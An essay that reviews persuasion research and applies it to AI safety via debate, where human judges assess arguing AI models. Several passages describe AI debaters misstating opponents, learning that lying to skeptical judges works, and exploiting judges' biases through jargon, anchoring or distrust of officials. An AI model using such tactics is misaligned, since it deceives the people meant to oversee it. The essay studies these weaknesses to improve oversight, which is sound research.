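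Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition adds a social motive. Guess and Coppock summarize its claim that rejecting a scientific consensus can be "expressively rational", because it confirms a person's membership of a group. Someone whose friends all think masks are useless gains little from being right about masks and could lose standing by saying they work. These groups need not be political parties. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes political outlook as only a rough indicator of the ties that matter to people.

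If people reason in order to protect such ties, those who reason best should also be best at explaining away unwelcome evidence. Kahan calls this motivated numeracy when the evidence is numerical. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) compares this view with the opposite one, that people fall for misleading partisan content because they reason too little. The difference matters for debate design, because a long exchange that makes the judge think hard should entrench a firm opinion if Kahan is right, but improve it if the other view is right. Taber and Lodge found that their best-informed students were the most biased, which favors Kahan's view, although knowing a lot about politics is not the same as reasoning well.

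### The search for backfire

If motivated reasoning is strong enough, evidence against a belief should make a person hold it more firmly, an effect researchers call backfire or backlash. Nyhan and Reifler reported it in 2010 after they added corrections to invented news stories on subjects such as Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and funding for stem cell research. Wood and Porter then ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of subjects and found backfire in only one, according to Guess and Coppock. In a later book, Wood and Porter tested more than 50 factual corrections and found no backfire.

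Vaccines are an awkward exception for debates on contested claims. Guess and Coppock also describe two experiments in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, whereas judges in debate experiments decide only whether a claim is true. A judge might accept a correction about a vaccine's side effects and still look for other reasons to refuse the vaccine.

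Guess and Coppock's own experiments gave randomly chosen groups different evidence, as they think the 1979 experiment should have done. They covered three subjects:

- **Gun control.** A representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw invented evidence for gun laws, invented evidence against them, or none, within weeks of the mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. Opinions on specific policies hardly moved. Evidence against gun laws reduced overall support by about 8 percentage points among people who had favored stricter laws, the very group in which one would look for backfire.
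- **The minimum wage.** Participants watched two videos, which argued for a higher minimum wage, against it, or one each way. Supporters and opponents both moved toward whatever the videos argued.
- **The death penalty.** Participants read two studies in various combinations. Compared with reading two studies against deterrence, reading two in favor raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents of the penalty alike.

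Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were clearly different from zero. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some published figures, putting the number of participants at 1,169 in the minimum-wage experiment and 686 in the death-penalty experiment, but doesn't change the conclusions. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people whose views moved against the evidence, so experiments like these can show that backfire is rare but can't rule it out.

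Coppock (2021) generalizes this in *Persuasion in Parallel*, arguing that people who disagree respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they change their minds but stay as far apart as before. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. Among people recruited online, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among people who worked in or around policymaking, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Support rose in every group, but about twice as much among Republicans. Coppock accepts that effects can differ in size, and insists mainly that they don't run in opposite directions.

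He makes an exception for messages about who supports a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. An AI debater who tells judges which party or institution holds a view could therefore push them apart, while a measurement of cloth masks would not.

Coppock also finds that a typical article or advertisement changes opinion by about five percentage points, and that between a third and a half of that change remains ten days later. If debates work no better than this, they will change the verdicts only of judges who were already close to undecided.

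### Disliking an argument and being moved by it

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lord and colleagues, along with Taber and Lodge, show convincingly that people rate unwelcome arguments as weak. Guess and Coppock confirm this, but find that the same arguments still shift people's beliefs. Coppock thinks proponents of motivated reasoning theories confuse people's dislike of a message with its effect on their beliefs.

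Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how strongly they believed claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and had them rate one argument for each claim. Good arguments offered statistics or causal explanations, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People could tell good arguments from bad, but according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as quality did. Whether they stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no difference.

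In a third experiment, some arguments contradicted themselves. For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann built left-leaning and right-leaning versions from nearly the same sentences, changing the order and the conclusion. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. They must have been responding to the conclusion, because the evidence was the same. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* records one successful replication, by the same research group.

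This is a strong result about ratings, but the factor of three depends on which arguments the researchers chose. A more absurd set of bad arguments would have made quality matter more. The experiments did not measure whether anyone's belief changed. Gerber and Green's supervisor would also give a lower rating to the report with the surprising conclusion. In a debate, a judge's comment that one side argued badly is not good evidence that the side had no effect, or that it argued worse than the other side.

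It is harder to settle whether the uneven ratings are irrational. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experimental designs often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Researchers typically give people on the left and the right the same evidence, vary whether it suits their politics, and attribute any difference in their responses to political motives. But people on the left and the right also start with different beliefs about the facts and trust different sources, and either of these could produce the same difference in someone who only wanted to be accurate. A mainstream judge and a skeptical judge who disagree about who won a debate on vaccines differ in all these ways.

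People can allow for a source's bias when deciding how much to trust it. In *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, a version of Bayes' rule that allows for a source's political leanings predicted participants' average beliefs to within 10 points on a 100-point scale, and usually within 5. Participants found a source more persuasive when it testified against its own leanings. A judge who knows that an AI debater has to argue one side should likewise discount most of what it writes and give more weight to its concessions.

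### Considering the opposite

Telling Taber and Lodge's students to be fair had little effect. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) thought that much bias comes from people failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on weighing evidence about social issues and one on testing impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

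A judge might apply this to the mask claim by asking whether the same laboratory test would have seemed sound if its results had favored cloth masks. The instruction gives the judge a specific task, whereas a request to be fair does little for people who already believe they are being fair.

Debate resembles the second method because the opposing debater presents the other possibility to the judge. But the judge still has to consider it, and Taber and Lodge's students used the extra time they spent on opposing arguments to think of objections. *Thinking about Believing* describes earlier work suggesting that messages change beliefs more often when they encourage people to think about explanations that conflict with their own. A debater could do this by asking the judge to suppose the claim is true and say what would follow. Judges may also do better if they expect someone to check their judgment.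 Gerber and Green mention another death-penalty experiment in which people's attitudes strongly predicted how they rated the evidence, except among those who had learned that the researchers would compare their evaluations with those of an expert panel.

### Two predictions for debate

Suppose a claim is true and the debater defending it makes the better case. Before the debate, mainstream judges give the claim an 80% chance of being true on average, and skeptical judges give it 20%. If biased assimilation applies to beliefs as well as ratings, each group will accept the points that suit it and use the rebuttals to dismiss the rest. Mainstream judges might rise to 85% and skeptical judges fall to 15%. Debate would then make mainstream judges more accurate and skeptical judges less accurate, and it would be less useful the more the judges disagreed at the start.

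If the two groups move in parallel, both will become more confident that the claim is true. If the arguments have a likelihood ratio of 2, the mainstream judges will go from 80% to 89% and the skeptical judges from 20% to 33%. A skeptical judge who started at 20% will still answer "false", but one who started above a third will switch to "true". An experiment that recorded only verdicts would miss most of this movement.

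The experiments with random assignment favor the second prediction, and polarization would now be surprising. But they mostly tested short, fixed messages about policy, and many gave people only one side. A debater can adapt to the judge and faces an opponent who tries to weaken its effect. Parallel movement also does not guarantee accuracy, because a more persuasive debater on the wrong side would mislead both groups. Biased judges can still move in the right direction, as did the simulated surgeon who discounted every unwelcome trial, but that surgeon still preferred the wrong operation after ten trials.

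## Hearing one side or both: what persuasion research found

During the Second World War, persuasion researchers began studying whether speakers should mention the arguments against their own position. They compared one-sided messages, which give only the supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also include opposing ones. Both kinds are meant to persuade the audience of the same conclusion.

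### The US Army and the war with Japan

Early in 1945, the US Army thought that hopes of a quick victory were hurting morale, and ordered that soldiers hear how much fighting remained. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield tested two ways of telling them. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their 1949 chapter on the test.

They recorded two versions of a radio program in which a commentator argued that beating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran for about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of the army the Americans had yet to fight and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided version repeated all of this and spent only four more minutes on points for the other side, such as American naval victories and Japan's shipping losses.

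The men answered a survey in the first week of April. A week later, eight platoons heard the one-sided program, eight heard the two-sided one and eight heard neither. All of them then answered some of the same questions, unaware that they were in an experiment. The researchers could match both questionnaires for 625 men. They counted a man as changing his mind if his estimate of the war's length moved by at least half a year. The table gives the percentage who moved to a longer estimate minus the percentage who moved to a shorter one, corrected for changes among the men who heard no program.

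| First estimate of the war's length | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Under two years, all men | 36 | 48 |
| Under two years, did not finish high school | 44 | 51 |
| Under two years, finished high school | 30 | 44 |
| Two years or more, all men | 52 | 23 |
| Two years or more, did not finish high school | 64 | −3 |
| Two years or more, finished high school | 39 | 54 |

The totals suggest giving both sides to people who disagree with you and one side to people who agree, but the breakdown by schooling makes the second recommendation look shaky. Among men who already expected a long war, high-school graduates responded better to both sides, so the advantage of giving one side comes entirely from the less educated men. Only about a quarter of the men expected a long war and about half had finished high school, which leaves perhaps 30 such men per program. The researchers put the odds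 of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in 100, but warned that the results for small groups were unstable. The result for men who disagreed is based on about three times as many people as the result for men who agreed, and is the same at both levels of schooling.

The two-sided program might have done better still if it had mentioned that the Soviet Union could join the war against Japan. Neither version did, because the Army could take no position on the question. Less than a week before the broadcasts, the Soviets had announced that they would not renew their nonaggression pact with Japan. When asked what was missing, 23% of the men who heard both sides wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard one side. Among men who expected a short war and a lot of Soviet help, 53% thought the one-sided program did a good job of giving the facts, but 37% thought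 so of the two-sided one. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a message that appears to cover everything loses credibility when listeners notice a gap.

Japan announced its surrender in August 1945, just over three months after victory in Europe, so three-quarters of the men had been right to expect a war of less than two years. The program that was better at persuading these men moved more of them away from the truth. An experimenter who used expert opinion as the answer key would have counted this as an improvement, because most military experts thought the evidence pointed to a long war.

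### Withstanding a later reply

In 1953, Lumsdaine and Janis tested how well one-sided and two-sided messages keep their effect after the audience hears an opposing message. High-school students heard a one-sided or a two-sided program arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. A week later, some of them heard a program that argued the opposite. The two versions worked about equally well on students who didn't hear the opposing program, but among those who did, the one-sided version lost nearly all of its effect while the two-sided version kept most of it.

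William McGuire explained results like this by analogy with vaccination. He thought that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, so a belief that nobody around them questions is like a body raised in a germ-free environment, which seems healthy but has no defenses. A weak dose of the opposing arguments, together with a refutation, should prompt the person to build defenses. Psychologists call this inoculation.

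McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students with four health beliefs that almost everyone at their university accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. A supportive defense gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational defense mentioned two arguments against it and refuted them in detail. An attack then developed two counterarguments, either the ones that the student had just seen refuted or new ones. Students rated their agreement from 1 to 15, and these are the averages when the defense came before the attack:

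| Defense | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The supportive defense produced the strongest belief before any attack, but it gave hardly any protection against one. Refutation protected the belief almost completely against the arguments it had addressed. It did not protect against new arguments in this study, although McGuire cites earlier experiments in which it helped somewhat. Students who received both defenses held up reasonably well against either attack. A defense after the attack worked about as well as one before it, although McGuire had expected the order to matter.

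For debate, this is a reason to doubt a judge's verdict after hearing only one adviser. The judge may sound very sure of the verdict but abandon it at the first good objection, and a test that ends when the adviser finishes would not detect this. But inoculation can protect a mistaken belief just as well as a true one. One of the four beliefs McGuire studied was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend.

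### Mentioning an argument and refuting it

Later researchers found that "two-sided" covered two different kinds of message. Suppose a speaker wants to convince you that surgical masks work better than cloth ones. In a nonrefutational message, the speaker admits that some cloth masks fit more snugly but doesn't answer the point. In a refutational message, the speaker adds that even the snug ones let more particles through than surgical masks in the same test. The Army's program was somewhere in between, since it accepted that American advantages were real but argued that the war would be long anyway.

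The distinction explains much of the disagreement among earlier experiments. Allen (1991) and O'Keefe (1999) each combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. Both found that refutational messages persuade better than one-sided ones, and that messages that merely mention the other side tend to persuade worse. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages, so the ranking is unlikely to be specific to one topic.

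The differences are small, though. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports O'Keefe's figures as correlations, where 0 means the kind of message makes no difference. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Nonrefutational messages were less persuasive, with a correlation of -0.05 across 65 studies. If half of all the people in the comparison are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that the refutational message persuades roughly 54% of its audience and the one-sided message 46%.

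Most choices about how to write a message have similarly small effects on persuasion. Across 1,149 experiments on 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story or use humor, the typical correlation was about 0.10. For 28 of the 30, the likely range of results in a new experiment ran from harm to benefit. These figures compare one message with another, so two messages could both be very persuasive and barely differ.

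Corrections shift a false belief much more when researchers have just created it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, found that corrections shifted beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation still influenced beliefs by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterward. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. People who have argued about vaccines for years have already come up with many reasons for their beliefs. Asking judges to justify their first answer before a debate might likewise make a wrong answer harder to correct.

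Refutation can also weaken belief in facts, a harm that studies miss if they measure only belief in the false claim. *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions* (2025) surveyed visitors to a website that rebuts climate myths, before and after they read a rebuttal. Belief in the myths fell, but some rebuttals also reduced belief in the facts. The three most effective rebuttals clearly explained what was true in place of the myth, while the three least effective did not. Visitors who started out most mistaken improved most, though they also had the most room to improve. People who look up a rebuttal are probably more open to one than most skeptics. An AI debater who is good at casting doubt could have the same effect as the weaker rebuttals, making a judge less sure of true claims as well as false ones.

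*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) tested two-sided messages on people who started out opposed to the scientific consensus. In three experiments with 1,124 participants in total, supporters of homeopathy read that some individual studies had found benefits and that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, more people gave up their belief if they read about the favorable studies first. After reading about them, participants rated research on homeopathy as more trustworthy, which made it awkward to dismiss the same research when it contradicted their belief. In the third experiment, participants did not rate how trustworthy the research was between the two texts, and the order no longer mattered. Overall, giving both kinds of evidence changed beliefs no more than giving the consensus alone.

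That result matters for debate design because asking the judge a question halfway through can change the verdict. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities after every round, and a judge who has just given a probability may feel some pressure to stay consistent with it.

Two-sided messages may do more for open-mindedness than for agreement. *When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) describes experiments by Xu and Petty on subjects such as abortion, where people's views rest on moral convictions. According to the homeopathy paper, these experiments made people say they were more open to the other side but did not change their attitudes. Openness alone is still useful in a debate judge, who has several more rounds to hear.

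### Two real opponents

In all of these experiments, one author decided what the audience would hear from the other side, which is not how politics usually works. Framing is the practice of stressing one consideration over others. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman criticized earlier framing research for showing people only one frame at a time. In experiments published in 2007, they gave people competing frames on questions such as whether to allow a hate group's rally, which can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

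Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people near the position their own values favored. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame could push people toward the other side. It is encouraging for debate that repetition didn't give weak frames the advantage. But Chong and Druckman identified strong frames by asking other people which ones they found effective. If a pool of judges shares a mistaken belief, the frames they find strong may be the misleading ones. In later work, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrived weeks apart, the later one usually had more influence. A debate avoids most of that problem by presenting both sides in one sitting.

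Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied a case much closer to the contested claims in debate experiments. In six online experiments, mostly about vaccination, people followed a public discussion in which someone denied the scientific evidence. The researchers varied whether an advocate for science replied and how. A topic rebuttal gave the facts, for example about a vaccine's safety record. A technique rebuttal exposed the trick in the denier's reasoning, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medical product is.

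The denier made people less favorable to vaccination and less willing to vaccinate, and the effect was largest when nobody answered. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the effect, including among groups inclined to believe the denier, and using both worked no better than using one. An AI debater on the right side of a claim could use either approach. Technique rebuttals look especially useful to a judge who cannot check sources, because the judge can still see whether an argument demands impossible proof. But a debater on the wrong side could falsely accuse an opponent of this, and the denier had no chance to reply in these experiments.

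### False balance

Hearing both sides can also mislead, because people who see two sides argue over a complicated scientific question tend to conclude that experts are evenly split. Journalists create this false balance when they give equal space to two positions even though nearly all experts hold one of them. *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* (BaerbelW and Cook, 2022) reports that American newspapers often covered climate change this way between 1988 and 2002, and that another analysis found false balance in 70% of US television coverage.

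Telling people how many experts take each side may not stop a two-sided presentation from distorting their sense of how much experts agree. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), everyone learned how many experts on a panel took each side of a question, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Ignorance of the numbers can't explain the effect, since they had the exact count. One possible explanation is that two opposing comments are easier to picture and remember than a count.

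A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience which side most of the evidence or most experts support, while acknowledging the disagreement. Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested such statements with articles about climate change. Balanced articles made people doubt how far scientists agree, and a statement about the consensus reduced that doubt. BaerbelW and Cook cite other studies in which these statements led to more accurate beliefs, and recommend a simple picture of expert agreement because too much detail can obscure the message. The statements seem to help, but Koehler's results suggest that they work poorly as a bare count in the same article as two lively arguments.

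BaerbelW and Cook advise scientists to decline invitations to debate whether humans are warming the planet, because taking part suggests that the question is open. Schmid and Betsch found that deniers do the most damage when no one answers them. The advice is consistent with that finding if refusing stops the event, but if the event goes ahead anyway, a scientist who stays away may make matters worse.

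Debate between AI systems gives both sides equal time, which BaerbelW and Cook object to, and a language model can argue for a false claim about as fluently as for a true one. Telling judges that researchers assign one debater to each answer regardless of the evidence might keep some of them from taking the format as a sign that experts disagree.

Adding a weight-of-evidence statement is a less promising remedy. Someone has to decide where the weight of evidence lies, and for the questions that debate is ultimately meant for, nobody outside the AI systems may know. Where experts agree, a judge told of the consensus may just follow it, and then researchers can't tell whether the arguments helped. It may be better to let one debater cite the consensus as evidence and the other contest it. The judge would then have to weigh expert agreement along with everything else, as people outside experiments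 have to do.

False balance also affects what people believe about expert agreement, which is what the experiments on balanced articles mostly measured. Debate experiments, however, score a judge's answer on whether the claim is true. Someone could think that scientists are split on cloth masks and still answer correctly because the particle measurements convinced them.

### From one author to two

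Someone writing a two-sided message can choose which opposing arguments to include and has an incentive to pick ones that are easy to refute, whereas an opponent in a debate will presumably pick the strongest. A debate would probably have filled the gap that the soldiers noticed in the Army's program, because an opponent arguing for a short war would have raised the Soviet Union in the opening speech. On this point, debate should serve a skeptical judge better than a message from a single author, however fair that author tries to be.

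An author can also misstate the other side's argument without anyone objecting. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* finds no general conflict between arguing responsibly and persuading people. But Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, compared faithful and inaccurate restatements of an opponent's argument in experiments and concluded that keeping to the standards of good argument may make a speaker less persuasive. A debater trained to win could therefore learn to misstate its opponent's argument, though the opponent can object and the judge can check the transcript to see who is right.

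Both debaters can use most of the persuasive techniques in this research, so the findings are little help in predicting which of them will win. For example, if refutation helps, both will refute. Messages that name their sources are slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.07 in 13 studies), but those studies mostly named good sources, whereas the debaters in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could also cite misinformation.

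Debate favors the truth only if something helps the honest side more than its opponent. Careful thought by the judge may do this. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that good arguments have a larger advantage over poor ones when people think harder about a message, for instance because the subject affects them personally. A long exchange between two critics should encourage such thought. But the studies behind this finding compared arguments that differed obviously in quality, such as strong evidence against weak evidence, and a capable AI system would rarely offer a judge an argument that looks weak.

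Judges may also discount what a debater writes because they know it has been told to win, but this discounting can fade. In a 1951 experiment that Schramm also reprints, Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the net share of cases in which opinion moved toward the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the figures were 12.3% and 14.0%. The students had learned equally many facts from both, and one explanation is that they came to separate what they had read from who wrote it. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain. If a judge dismissed a misleading argument about vaccines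 but came to believe it a month later, a debate experiment that recorded the verdict minutes after the last speech would miss the change.

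## What it means for debate to correct a biased judge

Whether a debate appears to have corrected judges depends partly on when researchers measure their beliefs, but more on which outcome they measure. A debate can persuade judges who were wrong to switch to the right answer, keep others from abandoning it, or make wrong judges less confident without changing their answers. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

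### Two debates with the same accuracy

Suppose 50 mainstream and 50 skeptical judges assess a claim on which the mainstream answer is correct. Two ways of running the debate both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%:

| | Before | After debate A | After debate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges who are right | 35 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Skeptical judges who are right | 15 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
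| Accuracy of all judges | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Beneficial reversals (wrong to right) | – | 12 | 18 |
| Harmful reversals (right to wrong) | – | 2 | 8 |

Suppose also that the 12 people who switched to the right answer in debate A were all mainstream judges. Then every skeptical judge who started out wrong stayed wrong, and the gap between the groups grew from 40 points to 64. Debate B narrowed the gap to 24 points, but four times as many people as in debate A switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a debate could narrow it by making mainstream judges less accurate.

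This happens with real judges too. When Carro and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.2 either a true or a false general belief and had it judge debates, its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5%, but its accuracy with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

The result also depends on how many judges are right at the start. If a share *a* of judges start out right, and the debate turns a share *h* of right answers wrong and a share *b* of wrong answers right, then

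accuracy afterwards = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

A debate that corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones raises accuracy from 50% to 55% if half the judges start out right. If 80% start out right, accuracy falls to 76%, although wrong judges are still twice as likely as right ones to change their answer. Accuracy improves only when the share of judges who start out right, *a*, is below *b*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *h* is the share of right answers spoiled. In this example, the threshold is two-thirds. Beneficial reversals alone are also little evidence that debate helps, since judges who tossed a coin before and after the debate would "correct" half of their wrong answers.

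If the verdicts will be used to train an AI system, debate A is probably worse than debate B. 72% of skeptical judges accept the false answer after debate A, compared with 52% after debate B. A debater that could tell which kind of judge it had would learn that lying to skeptics usually works.

### Confidence and the Brier score

Recording only true-or-false answers misses any change that stops short of a reversal, so Rahman and colleagues also track whether confidence moves toward the truth. One way is to count confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A judge whose confidence in a wrong answer falls from 80 to 50 then gains 30 points, but so does a judge whose confidence in a right answer rises from 60 to 90. The average can therefore rise even if no judge who was wrong has moved.

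Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Researchers often report it with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the claim, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For example:

- A judge gives 80% to a claim that is true: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The judge gives 80% to a claim that is false: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

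The average is 0.34. Someone who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the score penalizes unjustified confidence more than admitting ignorance.

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A judge who is right 90% of the time but always reports 60% is badly calibrated and scores 0.18, which is better. When judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100, researchers also have to decide what probability each rating stands for, because someone who answers "true" with a confidence of 20 presumably doesn't mean that the claim is 80% likely to be false.

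None of these measures shows whether the judge's general belief has changed.

### The argument that debate should work

Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting. They also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues explain that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, a debater who plays as well as possible under this rule never lies, and a judge can treat any argument the opponent fails to refute as proven.

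For a judge with firm beliefs, the argument needs four premises:

1. A false case contains a flaw that the opponent can find.
2. The opponent can show the flaw in a form that the judge can check.
3. The judge responds to the flaw whatever they believed before.
4. The debater on the false side can't exploit the judge's beliefs more than the debater on the true side can.

The claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than they have saved is false, but someone who lost a job or friends over refusing the vaccine has a large personal stake in it. A debater arguing for the claim might cite thousands of reports of people who died soon after vaccination.

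**Finding the flaw.** This flaw is easy to find, because the reports include people who would have died anyway. If 1% of a population dies each year, about 190 of every million people vaccinated will die within a week of the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect. Subtler errors need a more capable opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged. Debate beat a single adviser in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and made no difference in the two where the critic was no better. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but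 it makes sense that a critic that can't spot errors doesn't help the judge.

The judge can check the arithmetic about deaths within a week of vaccination much more easily than the number of lives the vaccines saved, which depends on trials, death records and comparisons between countries. Irving and colleagues illustrate the easy case with a game in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel. A debater who lies about the color of a pixel loses as soon as the opponent reveals it. A judge who sees only what the debaters write about vaccines has no comparable direct evidence to settle a dispute.

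For claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They are confident in this method only when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Evidence on vaccines does not combine this simply, because a weakness in one study may or may not matter depending on what the others found.

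The judge also has to check the arguments itself. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. One of the other judges did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing a single adviser, but in 31% after a debate. It tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. People may instead check selectively, as Taber and Lodge's students did.

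Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument will help if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. They also point out that a refutation may rely on something both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, two AI debaters might both assume that official death records are roughly accurate, so neither would defend them. A judge who thinks officials falsify the records would then dismiss the refutation, and neither debater would have addressed the reason. Letting judges ask questions should help, because the judge can raise the objection. But the debate then turns to whether officials are honest, which is even harder to check from a transcript.

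Opinions about the AI system can also act as prior beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people a language model's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them research the answers online. After the research, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

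The experiments on persuasion suggest that most people respond to unwelcome evidence, though often too little to change their verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest selecting, training and combining judges, and asking them what is known about a question instead of what they believe. Researchers could also avoid questions that people judge badly, but that might rule out most contested claims.

Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias. That would help the judge reach the truth if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hinder the judge otherwise.

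There is evidence that judges respond to tactics unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information). The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side, and those who could were less likely to choose it. Speaking order made a bigger difference. When the truthful side spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second.

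Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one of six language models and backfired with none, so a typical attempt at manipulation may work less well. The tactics also worked for both sides. If honest and dishonest debaters use jargon equally well, it adds noise to the verdicts without favoring lies.

An appeal to the judge's beliefs is different because only one side can make it. On the vaccine claim, the debater on the false side can tell a skeptical judge that the agencies behind the figures have misled the public before. If the appeal works, the judge will discount the truthful side's evidence and may keep the wrong answer. With a mainstream judge, the truthful debater has the advantage and can appeal to the judge's trust in doctors. So the fourth premise is most likely to fail for the judges debate is supposed to correct. Nobody has tested this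 in the detective stories, where judges had no stake in who was guilty. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone.

### Mistakes that a debater can predict

A debater can plan around a judge's mistakes only if those mistakes are predictable. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the ideal judge as someone who starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each piece of evidence. Real judges fall short of this, and according to the paper, a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge as a hacker does in software.

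In a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to make debate withstand such mistakes. He models the judge as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers questions:

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*.

Here *X* is the set of possible questions and *Y* is the set of possible answers. The Δ means that the judge *H* gives each answer with some probability, since the same person may answer differently on different days. The full case for a claim is a huge tree of smaller questions. The judge answers the questions at the ends of the branches, but with debate the judge doesn't have to go through the whole tree.

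Asking the judge the same question several times removes most random errors, but not systematic ones. A judge who thinks officials fake death records will give the same answer every time, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

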